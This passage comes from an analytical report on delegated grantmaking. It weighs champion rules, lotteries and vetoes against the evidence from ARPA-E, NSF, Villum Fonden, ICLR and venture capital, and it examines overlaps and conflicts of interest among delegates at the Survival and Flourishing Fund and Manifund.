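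The directors took the reviewers' scores into account. One more point of average score raised a proposal's chance of funding by about 19 percentage points. But they paid much more attention to praise than to criticism. Among proposals with the same lowest score, one more point from the most favourable reviewer raised the chance by 16 percentage points. Among those with the same highest score, a higher score from the least favourable reviewer made almost no difference.

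Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score, though the word appeared in only 2% of reviews. Several told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and read the comments. They also wanted each programme to try several technical approaches, which a reviewer who sees only a few of the proposals can't arrange.

The projects that an average would have excluded did about as well as the others. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had led to a publication, a patent application or commercial progress, such as private investment. After adjustment for grant size, programme and organisation type, the two groups differed by less than six percentage points on each measure.

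This is encouraging, but 165 projects are too few to show that the groups were equal. The true difference in patent applications could be 20 points in either direction. The measures also cover six years at most, while it may take decades to learn whether a new energy technology succeeds. Nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved, so the directors' choices could have been better or worse than the panel's.

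Directors also have advantages that most regrantors lack. They work full-time and read expert reviews before overruling them. The agency also changes projects' budgets, milestones and timelines after the projects start, according to a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Some of the projects may have done well because of these changes. Manifund's regrantors had little contact with their grantees after the grants were paid.

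### Small grants without reviewers

From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let individual programme officers approve some grants without outside review. Under its Small Grants for Exploratory Research programme, any officer could award up to $200,000, and later more, for a risky or urgent idea. The researcher usually talked to the officer first and then sent a proposal of a few pages. The foundation made 4,972 of these awards, worth $284 million in total.

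Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, reported that more than 10% of the awards led to transformative results. They compare this with the National Academies' suggestion to expect such results from about 3% of high-risk projects. They interviewed staff, analysed citations and surveyed over 4,000 grantees, 80% of whom replied. To find the best examples, analysts started with projects that the grantee or programme officer had described as transformative, then looked for evidence of their importance.

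One award supported early work on reading DNA by passing it through tiny pores, before any refereed paper had suggested the idea. A panel might well have refused to fund the work, but it led to an active field of research.

But the 10% figure deserves little weight. Wagner and Alexander equate this kind of success with creating new fields of science. Ten per cent of the awards is about 500, and it is hard to believe that grants averaging under $60,000 started 500 new fields in 16 years. Wagner and Alexander also had no comparison group, so the share might have been just as high if they had asked holders of ordinary grants the same questions.

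The evidence on how staff used their freedom is better. Officers could have spent 5% of the foundation's budget this way, but a 2001 review found they had spent about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspected that the foundation didn't reward staff for taking risks, and that officers mostly backed projects likely to succeed. Only a quarter of the grantees surveyed said fear of a panel's reaction was an extremely important reason for applying. A donor who wants bold grants therefore has to do more than allow them. The FTX Future Fund had a similar experience, since more than half of its regrantors had made no grants by June 2022.

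The awards worked well as a first step. Two-thirds of the grantees who responded had used their results in an ordinary proposal, or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had already won a grant. This suggests a useful division of labour, in which one person approves a cheap trial and a panel judges the results before anyone spends much more.

### One decisive vote each

Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, lets individual reviewers overrule the panel in its programme for unorthodox ideas. Three reviewers from outside Denmark score each proposal without knowing who wrote it or talking to each other. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment* (2024), each reviewer also has one decisive vote for a proposal they find truly extraordinary, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that gets one. The grants are worth up to 2 million kroner (roughly $300,000) and last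 up to two years.

The programme made 49 grants from more than 400 applicants in 2023, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The unorthodox research ideas still have golden days* (2023). It had 21 reviewers in 2025, according to Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025). With those numbers, decisive votes could account for at most 21 of the 49 grants, and probably fewer, because some of the proposals chosen by decisive vote would have scored well anyway.

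A vote that reviewers can use only once should make them choose carefully. A regrantor's budget has the same effect, but the effect is weaker if the budget is large and the grants are small.

There is little evidence on whether the votes improve the research. *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023) found that grantees felt the conditions were less intrusive than those of mainstream grants, but anonymity and the programme's other rules could explain that. Nobody seems to have compared the results of proposals saved by one vote with those of proposals that won on their scores.

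As a substitute, Wang used research much closer to AI safety. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects, and many of those papers later appear elsewhere. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 and imagined that the conference had room for 10% more papers each year. The table compares the two-year citation ranks of the papers that different rules would have chosen with those of papers drawn at random from the same pool.

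| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a random draw, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Most isolated supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last rule looks for papers with a large gap between the best and second-best scores, after allowing for the average. It did no better than chance. In another test, Wang compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who rated it above the acceptance bar. The two groups hardly differed in citations.

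The highest single score worked nearly as well as the average, so a reviewer's enthusiasm was informative, but it was no more informative when all the other reviewers disagreed. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a lone supporter has usually seen something the others missed.

Wang's study is weaker evidence against champion rules, because it measured average citations. These rules are meant to find rare successes, and one could choose worse papers on average and still find the one that changes the field. The reviewers could also give a high score without using up a scarce vote. Wang could find later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

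### What venture capitalists do

Venture capitalists have good reason to care about rare successes, and many use champion rules. Malenko and colleagues surveyed 55 of the largest firms that invest in US start-ups, and 35 replied. In seed rounds, the earliest investments, 60% let one partner go ahead whatever the others think, and another 30% let one partner go ahead unless somebody vetoes the deal. At the next stage only 20% use a champion rule, and for mature companies even fewer do. *Catching outliers*, the final version of the paper, reports that firms use the rule to catch outliers.

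The change of rule between seed and later rounds matches a change in returns. In the data that Malenko and colleagues obtained, at least three-quarters of seed investments returned nothing, while the top 1% returned at least 125 times the money invested. In later rounds, the median investment returned 0.3 times the money invested, and the top 1% returned at least 20 times.

Malenko and colleagues also worked through an example in which five partners make 25 early investments. The chance that at least one returns ten times the money is 56% under a champion rule, where one partner's support is enough, 20% if three partners must agree and 15% if all five must. The model assumes extreme traits and unrelated opinions, and they acknowledge that assuming unrelated opinions exaggerates the difference. The champion rule's advantage also depends on the partners wanting the same thing. If each is too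 fond of their own pet projects, a majority vote does better.

The survey shows that people with a lot of money at stake believe in the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule earns them more. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions*, have more direct evidence from over 18,500 scores that judges at a US start-up accelerator gave to more than 7,000 applicants. They find that requiring consensus picks better start-ups on average, but that a champion rule produces much more varied results and may be better at finding the very best ones.

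A judge's score for the same start-up could also differ by up to 25% depending on whether the judge worked alone or with colleagues, and scores given after a group discussion led to better choices. This is a reason to let delegates discuss projects before each decides alone, as the S-process does. A regrantor who never talks to the others loses that benefit, though too much discussion could lead regrantors to all favour the same projects.

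### When one yes is too many

The 46% chance of funding a bad project is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which critics of the FTX Future Fund's regranting had raised as a concern. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named and analysed it in 2016. The larger the group, the more likely its most optimistic member is to be badly wrong.

For most grants this isn't a serious problem. If the bad project only wastes $50,000, the expected loss is 0.46 × $50,000, or $23,000. A donor who hopes for a few enormous successes can afford many losses of that size, and each delegate's budget limits the total loss.

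The curse matters when a project can do more damage than it costs. Suppose the same $50,000 pays someone to publish a dangerous technique, and publishing it does $10 million of harm. The expected loss is now $4.6 million. If one delegate funds the work, the 11 who said no can't undo the publication.

The 46% figure is also correct only if all 12 delegates consider the project. That is realistic for the S-process, where recommenders skim every application. Regrantors mostly see different projects, so the risk is lower unless the applicant approaches one regrantor after another.

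Giving each delegate a veto could stop harmful grants, but it would also block many good ones. If each of the other 11 delegates has a 5% chance of wrongly seeing danger in a good project, at least one will block it 43% of the time. Requiring two objections reduces this to 10%. If each delegate has an even chance of noticing the danger in a plainly dangerous project, at least two of the 11 will still notice it 99% of the time. A donor could therefore let one delegate approve a grant unless two others object that it would do harm, not just that it would waste money.

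### Making every scientist a funder

Delegation could go much further. In 2014 Johan Bollen and his colleagues suggested replacing grant proposals and review panels with a system in which every scientist gets the same basic sum each year and must pass on a fixed share of everything they receive to other scientists.

Suppose the basic sum is $100,000 and scientists must pass on half of everything they receive. A scientist whom nobody chooses keeps $50,000. The average scientist receives another $100,000 from colleagues and keeps $100,000 of the combined $200,000. A scientist who receives $1 million from colleagues keeps $550,000 and decides who gets the other $550,000. The people whom others trust most therefore have the most influence, and no central donor has to identify them.

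Bollen and his colleagues simulated the scheme by assuming that scientists would give money to the people they cite. The simulated money was distributed much like grants from the main US science agencies. If that is right, the scheme could produce a similar distribution without anyone writing or reviewing proposals. But scientists give up no money when they cite a rival, and they might be much less generous with real funds. The simulation also can't show whether the research would be any better.

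The scheme has weaknesses. Friends could agree to fund each other, and a ban on gifts to recent co-authors would stop only the simplest of these trades. Some scientists would attract money because they are well known. A laboratory that needs expensive equipment for ten years couldn't rely on gifts that might stop next year.

Manifund's EA Community Choice round resembled this idea on a small scale, since participants received money that they could only give away. But the projects they chose didn't have to pass any of it on. Manifund's plan to offer budgets to successful grantees is closer, though Manifund still chooses who gets them. Manifund could test the full idea cheaply by asking every grantee to pass on 10% of their grant to someone outside their own organisation.

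### Could a lottery do as well?

Delegates are worth recruiting only if they choose better than chance. Several science funders already leave some choices to chance. According to RoRI, a jury in Austria's 1000 Ideas programme decides which proposals are good enough, and a partial lottery then determines which of them get money. Villum Fonden had so many applicants in 2025 that it drew lots to decide who could submit a full proposal, according to *Villum Experiment 2025* (2025).

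The case for a lottery is that reviewers can't reliably separate proposals of similar quality. Wang cites an Australian study which estimated that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. A draw avoids arguments about such cases. It also avoids favouritism, and on average its choices are as varied as the pool.

A fair test would compare a delegate's picks with a random draw from the same pool of plausible projects, since almost anyone can beat a draw that includes hopeless ones. The reviewers in grantmaking.ai's summer 2026 round could easily have run this test. They endorsed 91 projects and had money for 33, so they could have chosen half of the 33 themselves and drawn the rest at random from the other endorsed projects.

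But one round would be far too small to compare hit rates. A funder would need about 430 grants of each kind to reliably distinguish a hit rate of 10% from one of 5%, and Manifund's regrantors made 331 grants in three years. Comparing more common outcomes would take fewer grants. If 65% of the delegates' grantees were still working in the field two years later, compared with 50% of those chosen by lot, about 170 grants of each kind would be enough to show the difference, a number several funders could manage together.

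### What to expect from AI safety delegates

Delegates who decide alone will very probably fund a different and more varied set of projects than a panel would. More than half of ARPA-E's completed projects would not have been funded if the agency had selected by average reviewer score, and 54 of the 80 projects in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round received money from only one of its three tracks. The difference will be smaller if the delegates think alike or copy each other.

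The effect on hits is less certain and depends on what the donor counts. Suppose the 12 delegates, with the error rates given earlier, consider 100 projects, five of them excellent but unusual and 95 bad.

| Supporters needed | Grants made | Hits found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 4.7 | 10% |
| 2 | 15 | 3.6 | 24% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.2 | 54% |

Delegates who use the champion rule miss the fewest excellent projects but have the lowest hit rate, so a donor who judged the three groups by hit rate would conclude that these delegates were the worst.

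Accepting one supporter instead of two adds about one hit and 33 grants, so it is worthwhile only if a hit is worth more than about 33 times the cost of a typical grant. A funder who believes that the best AI safety grants do hundreds of times as much good as the same money would do elsewhere should accept one supporter, while a funder who thinks they do ten times as much should require two.

Whether one person should decide also depends on how much money there is. A donor who can afford only 15 grants and picks them at random from the 48 projects with at least one supporter will find about 1.5 hits, compared with 3.6 if the donor requires two supporters. Delegates who can tell which of their own favourites are best would narrow this gap. Otherwise, letting one person decide makes most sense when money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, which Manifund expects to be the case in AI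 safety soon.

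## Do delegates fund the people they know?

A regrantor who has mentored an applicant, as Hubinger had mentored Hoogland of Timaeus, knows far more about them than a stranger could learn from a proposal. But a regrantor might make the same grant merely out of fondness for a former student, and nobody could tell the difference from the grant alone.

Delegates may fund people they know because they can judge their work better or because they favour them. Distinguishing these explanations requires data on the quality of both the applicants they funded and those they rejected, which no AI safety programme has published. The best evidence comes from medical research, where the economist Danielle Li found a way to measure both effects.

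### What reviewers know and whom they favour

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) examined 93,558 NIH grant applications. It classed a reviewer as "related" to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The average applicant had two related reviewers on a committee of about 30.

Reviewers cite good scientists more often, so a simple comparison would not separate favouritism from merit. Li therefore compared applicants who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of long-serving ones. On each committee, about 17 members serve four-year terms and the other 13 come in as needed. The long-serving members do more of the initial assessments and have more influence, but the two groups have very similar scientific records.

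Li also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. Scientists often apply for these grants when the research is nearly finished and publish it whether or not they get the money, so she counted later citations to the resulting papers.

She found both effects. One more related long-serving reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to quality, a small advantage given the average chance of 21.4%. But committees were also better at judging applicants with related reviewers, which hurt some weak applicants. An extra 100 future citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for an applicant with a related long-serving reviewer, compared with 0.67 points for one without.

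Li estimated that if committees had treated related applicants like everyone else, 2.7% of applications would have had a different result, and the funded research would have earned 2% to 3% fewer citations. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. This is a good reason not to exclude everyone who knows an applicant's work, but a weak argument for seeking them out.

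Some regrants involve the kind of tie that Li studied. When Ethan Perez gave $100,000 to Forethought through Manifund, he wrote that its work had been among the biggest influences on his own research. Hubinger's tie to Hoogland was closer. NIH bars an applicant's advisers, co-authors and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application, so Li's results offer little evidence about mentors and none about housemates. The reviewers she studied could also be outvoted by many other reviewers, whereas a regrantor's knowledge and bias both fully affect the decision.

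Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied how scores depend on the distance between a proposal and the reviewer's own expertise. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), reviewers in a blinded experiment on the same question were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. Perhaps reviewers are more lenient towards people they recognise while being stricter about work they understand.

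Two Swedish studies of medical grants, by Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold in 1997 and by Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten in 2008, found that applicants affiliated with a reviewer got higher scores than their publication records would predict. In the 1997 study, the affiliated reviewers had stayed out of the scoring and their colleagues gave the higher scores, which suggests that recusal may not be enough to prevent favoritism. Neither study measured how the applicants' later work turned out, so some of the advantage may have reflected real knowledge of the applicants.

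### Investors with something in common

Venture capital has a clearer measure of success, but the evidence there is mixed. Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016), in *The cost of friendship*, found that investors with the same ethnic, educational or career background are more likely to invest together, and that these investments are less likely to succeed. They did not measure friendship itself. The harm was greatest in early-stage deals, and they attribute most of it to poor decisions after the investment. Regrantors make few decisions after a grant, so they may avoid much of this harm.

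According to *Researchers find venture capitalists do better investing in start-ups run by entrepreneurs* (2014), Deepak Hegde and Justin Tumlinson found that investors were more likely to back start-ups run by executives of their own ethnicity, particularly when the start-up's chances were poor. They also found that these investments did better than others.

Tumlinson and Hegde (2016) argue that an investor might sensibly accept a weaker-looking candidate from their own circle because they can judge that candidate's strengths more reliably and help more after the deal. The same reasons might apply to a regrantor who funds a friend on thin evidence. But the paper measures social closeness by shared ethnicity, which is a crude proxy for knowing someone, so it only weakly supports funding friends.

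### The same names on several lists

The AI safety programmes publish enough names to show how much their delegates overlap. The table compares four lists and, for Manifund, counts only the regrantors who gave more than $100 in the 2025 cycle.

| List | Named people | Also on another list |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund speculators, February 2025 | 18 | 9 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund recommenders, 2024 and 2025 | 12 | 7 |
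| Lightcone Commons evaluators, November 2026 | 15 | 7 |
| Manifund regrantors, 2025 cycle | 12 | 1 |

The lists contain 44 people, 11 of whom appear more than once. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares have been speculators, recommenders and evaluators, as has Oliver Habryka if one counts the 2021 round. Lightcone Commons draws most heavily on people who already direct money elsewhere. Besides the seven in the table, it includes Caleb Parikh, who ran the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lowe Lundin, who runs its successor.

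Manifund's regrantors overlap much less with the other lists. Only Richard Ngo appears on one, so an applicant who fails to interest the Survival and Flourishing Fund can try a mostly different group of people at Manifund.

These counts are minimums because more than half of the speculators are anonymous, as were six of the twelve recommenders in 2024 and three in 2025.

### Delegates whose own organisations get grants

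Several delegates of the Survival and Flourishing Fund lead or founded organisations that it supports. The amounts come from the fund's recommendations for 2024 and 2025.

| Organisation | Delegate | Role at the fund | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Oliver Habryka | Speculator | $513,500 | $1,311,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares | Recommenders in 2025 | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
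| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | Deger Turan | Recommender in 2024, speculator | None | $750,000 |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, Cambridge | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Recommender in 2025 | $280,000 | None |
| Balsa Policy Institute | Zvi Mowshowitz | Recommender in both years, speculator | $33,000 | None |
| Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab, Australian National University | Seth Lazar | Speculator | $32,000 | None |

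These six organisations account for about $4.6 million, or 9% of what the two rounds recommended. Anonymous delegates may lead others.

The overlap shows that the fund is exposed to capture, but it doesn't prove that anyone did a favour. Tallinn picks delegates who know the field, and such people often run organisations in it. Some held their roles at a different time from the grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, is named as a recommender only in the year after his programme was funded.

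Manifund's regrantors also lead or work for organisations that other delegates support. Ryan Kidd's organisation, MATS, received $928,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund over the two years. Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla work at the AI Futures Project, which received $2.5 million. In May 2025 fellow regrantors Kidd, Neel Nanda and Austin Chen each gave about $5,000 to the project's AI 2027 team.

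Delegates who fund each other's organisations can create a conflict of interest even without making a deal. A delegate who hopes for a grant from another delegate next year has a reason to judge that person's project generously this year. A rule against funding one's own employer doesn't remove this incentive.

### Recusal when one supporter is enough

In the S-process, recommenders declare their conflicts of interest at the start and vote on how to treat them. A recommender with a conflict can't give the applicant money and must stay out of the discussion except to answer questions about the applicant.

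Mowshowitz has pointed out that recusal matters less than one would think, because other recommenders can fund the same group. Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, would both fund an organisation that Ana runs. If Ana recuses herself, Ben may well pay the whole sum, so the organisation loses nothing. If Ana were its only supporter, it would get nothing, as the rule intends.

Bourgon and Soares, who lead MIRI, were both on the six-member Main Track in 2025. That track gave MIRI only $46,000, while the Freedom Track gave it $1,561,000. One would expect this split if the two men recused themselves and people on another panel independently admired MIRI's work, but also if the others were being generous to colleagues, as in the 1997 Swedish study. Most of the money, $1,392,000, was a one-for-one matching pledge, so it also depended on outside donors.

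Balsa's $33,000 in 2024 came entirely from the Freedom Track, and Mowshowitz was on that track's panel. If he followed the rules, at least one of the other two members chose to fund it. A decision by a panel without him would have been more reassuring, but the sum was small.

Speculation Grants are harder to check because the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't publish who made each one. The fund describes a recusal rule for recommenders whose own earlier Speculation Grants are being valued in the round, but doesn't say whether speculators may fund their own organisations. Over the two years, Lightcone received $570,000 in Speculation Grants, Lazar's lab received $480,000 and MIRI received $255,000. Nothing in the record suggests that Habryka, Soares or Lazar approved any of this money, but outsiders can't rule it out. The fund could settle the question by naming the speculator behind each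 grant, or at least by stating that it never allows speculators to fund their own organisations.

### Reasons, rotation and anonymity

Manifund relies mainly on public disclosure. Its dashboard lists 25 regrantor contributions to the eight largest projects of the 2025 cycle and shows a written reason for 19 of them, which made up 94% of the money.

Some delegates disclose ties to the grantee when they publish their reasons for a grant. Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000 and disclosed that her employer had been working with it on new projects. Larsen added a conflict-of-interest note to his $10,000 grant to Lightcone. Nanda wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply before giving it $200,000. These ties did not stop the grants, but the disclosures help readers judge how much weight to give each endorsement. Because the grants were public, Richardson could also criticise Hendrycks's grant to his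 own organisation's publication.

Public reasons are limited because they cover only the grants that regrantors make. A regrantor who never answers messages from strangers doesn't have to explain why.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has rotated its recommenders unevenly. None of the three named members of the 2024 Main Track is named as a recommender in 2025. On the smaller tracks, Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman all returned. Mowshowitz and Watson held two of the Freedom Track's three places in both years, and that track directed $14 million in 2025.

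People also move between roles. Five of the nine recommenders named in 2025 were on the list of speculators that February. A recommender who steps down but keeps a speculator's budget still helps decide who can enter the next round.

Anonymity protects recommenders from lobbying and flattery, and lets them be honest about people they will meet again. But it also prevents anyone except insiders from checking for conflicts of interest. The fund could put a mark beside each grant for every recommender who was recused, as it already does for those who disown a grant. In such a small field, readers might be able to identify an anonymous recommender from a few marks, so the fund could publish yearly totals of recusals instead.

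### A separate track for outsiders

In 2024, about 93% of the Fairness Track's money went to organisations that neither of the other tracks supported. That share fell to 28% in 2025, when it went to only three grantees: the AI & Democracy Foundation, a lab at Cornell and a collaboration at Berkeley.

The Fairness Track had one returning member and two new ones, and the boundaries between tracks had loosened. These changes may explain some of the fall. But the track also gave almost no money in 2025 to applicants without a Speculation Grant. If insiders decide which applicants to admit, a panel of outsiders can choose only among people the insiders already like, so it probably needs its own way to admit applicants.

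The panel of outside organisations that advised on disputed grants in 2026 also had ties to the fund. Manifund names four members, and three of them had received money in the 2025 round: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. They know the field well, but they are less independent because they benefit from the fund's goodwill.

Grantees' locations offer another rough check, although the published lists seldom include them. Manifund's regrantors have funded a group in Sydney and paid for travel to a conference in New Zealand, and the 2025 S-process funded a hub in Singapore. But funders or their colleagues may still know applicants who are far from California. Becker, for example, backed the Sydney group largely on his colleagues' word.

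### How small is the field?

People who defend delegates funding their acquaintances usually argue that everyone in a small field knows everyone else, so a programme that excluded acquaintances would have nobody left to judge the applications. This is partly right, but how far it holds depends on whether delegates know the same people.

Suppose a field has 1,000 people and each of 12 recommenders knows 100 of them. If their circles are unrelated, an applicant has a 72% chance of knowing at least one recommender (1 − 0.9¹²). Acquaintance would then be common but fairly harmless, because a strict rule against judging acquaintances would still leave the average applicant with about 11 of the 12 recommenders.

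If all 12 delegates know the same 100 applicants, who make up 10% of the pool, the strict rule would leave nobody to assess those 100. Without the rule, the other 900 would compete against applicants the whole panel knows. A small field makes the first situation unavoidable, while the second results from how a programme chooses its delegates.

The harm to outsiders may not show up in the applications. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li describes a student from a minority group or a rural institution who sees a "very clubby" field and decides not to enter it. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, she also says that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their work and their applications. Her estimate of the value of related reviewers leaves out these losses because it covers only people who applied.

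### What would settle it

To find out whether its delegates favour friends, a programme would need to record every tie between delegates and applicants, then follow both funded and rejected applicants for a few years. If delegates hold friends to a lower standard, the weakest projects they fund from friends should do worse than the weakest they fund from strangers. Comparing average results could mislead, because a delegate may know many excellent people and still fund a few weak applicants as favours.

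The Survival and Flourishing Fund is in the best position to try this because several of its recommenders rate the same applicant. It could check whether recommenders who know the applicant give higher ratings than those who don't, and which group's ratings better predict later results. In 2026, each recommender had to evaluate at least 50 applications, so one round required at least 600 evaluations. A few rounds might reveal a large bias, but not one as small as Li found with more than 90,000 applications.

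Hiding applicants' names would be a more direct test, but it would be difficult. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* had reviewers read 1,200 NIH applications in standard and redacted form, and found that redaction made applicants harder to identify but didn't hide them completely. Guessing would be much easier in AI safety, where a description of the work often reveals who is doing it. Recommenders could still give quick first ratings to summaries without names, then see the names before giving final ratings. The fund would learn which applicants' ratings rose when the names appeared, and could check a few years later whether those applicants deserved the higher ratings.
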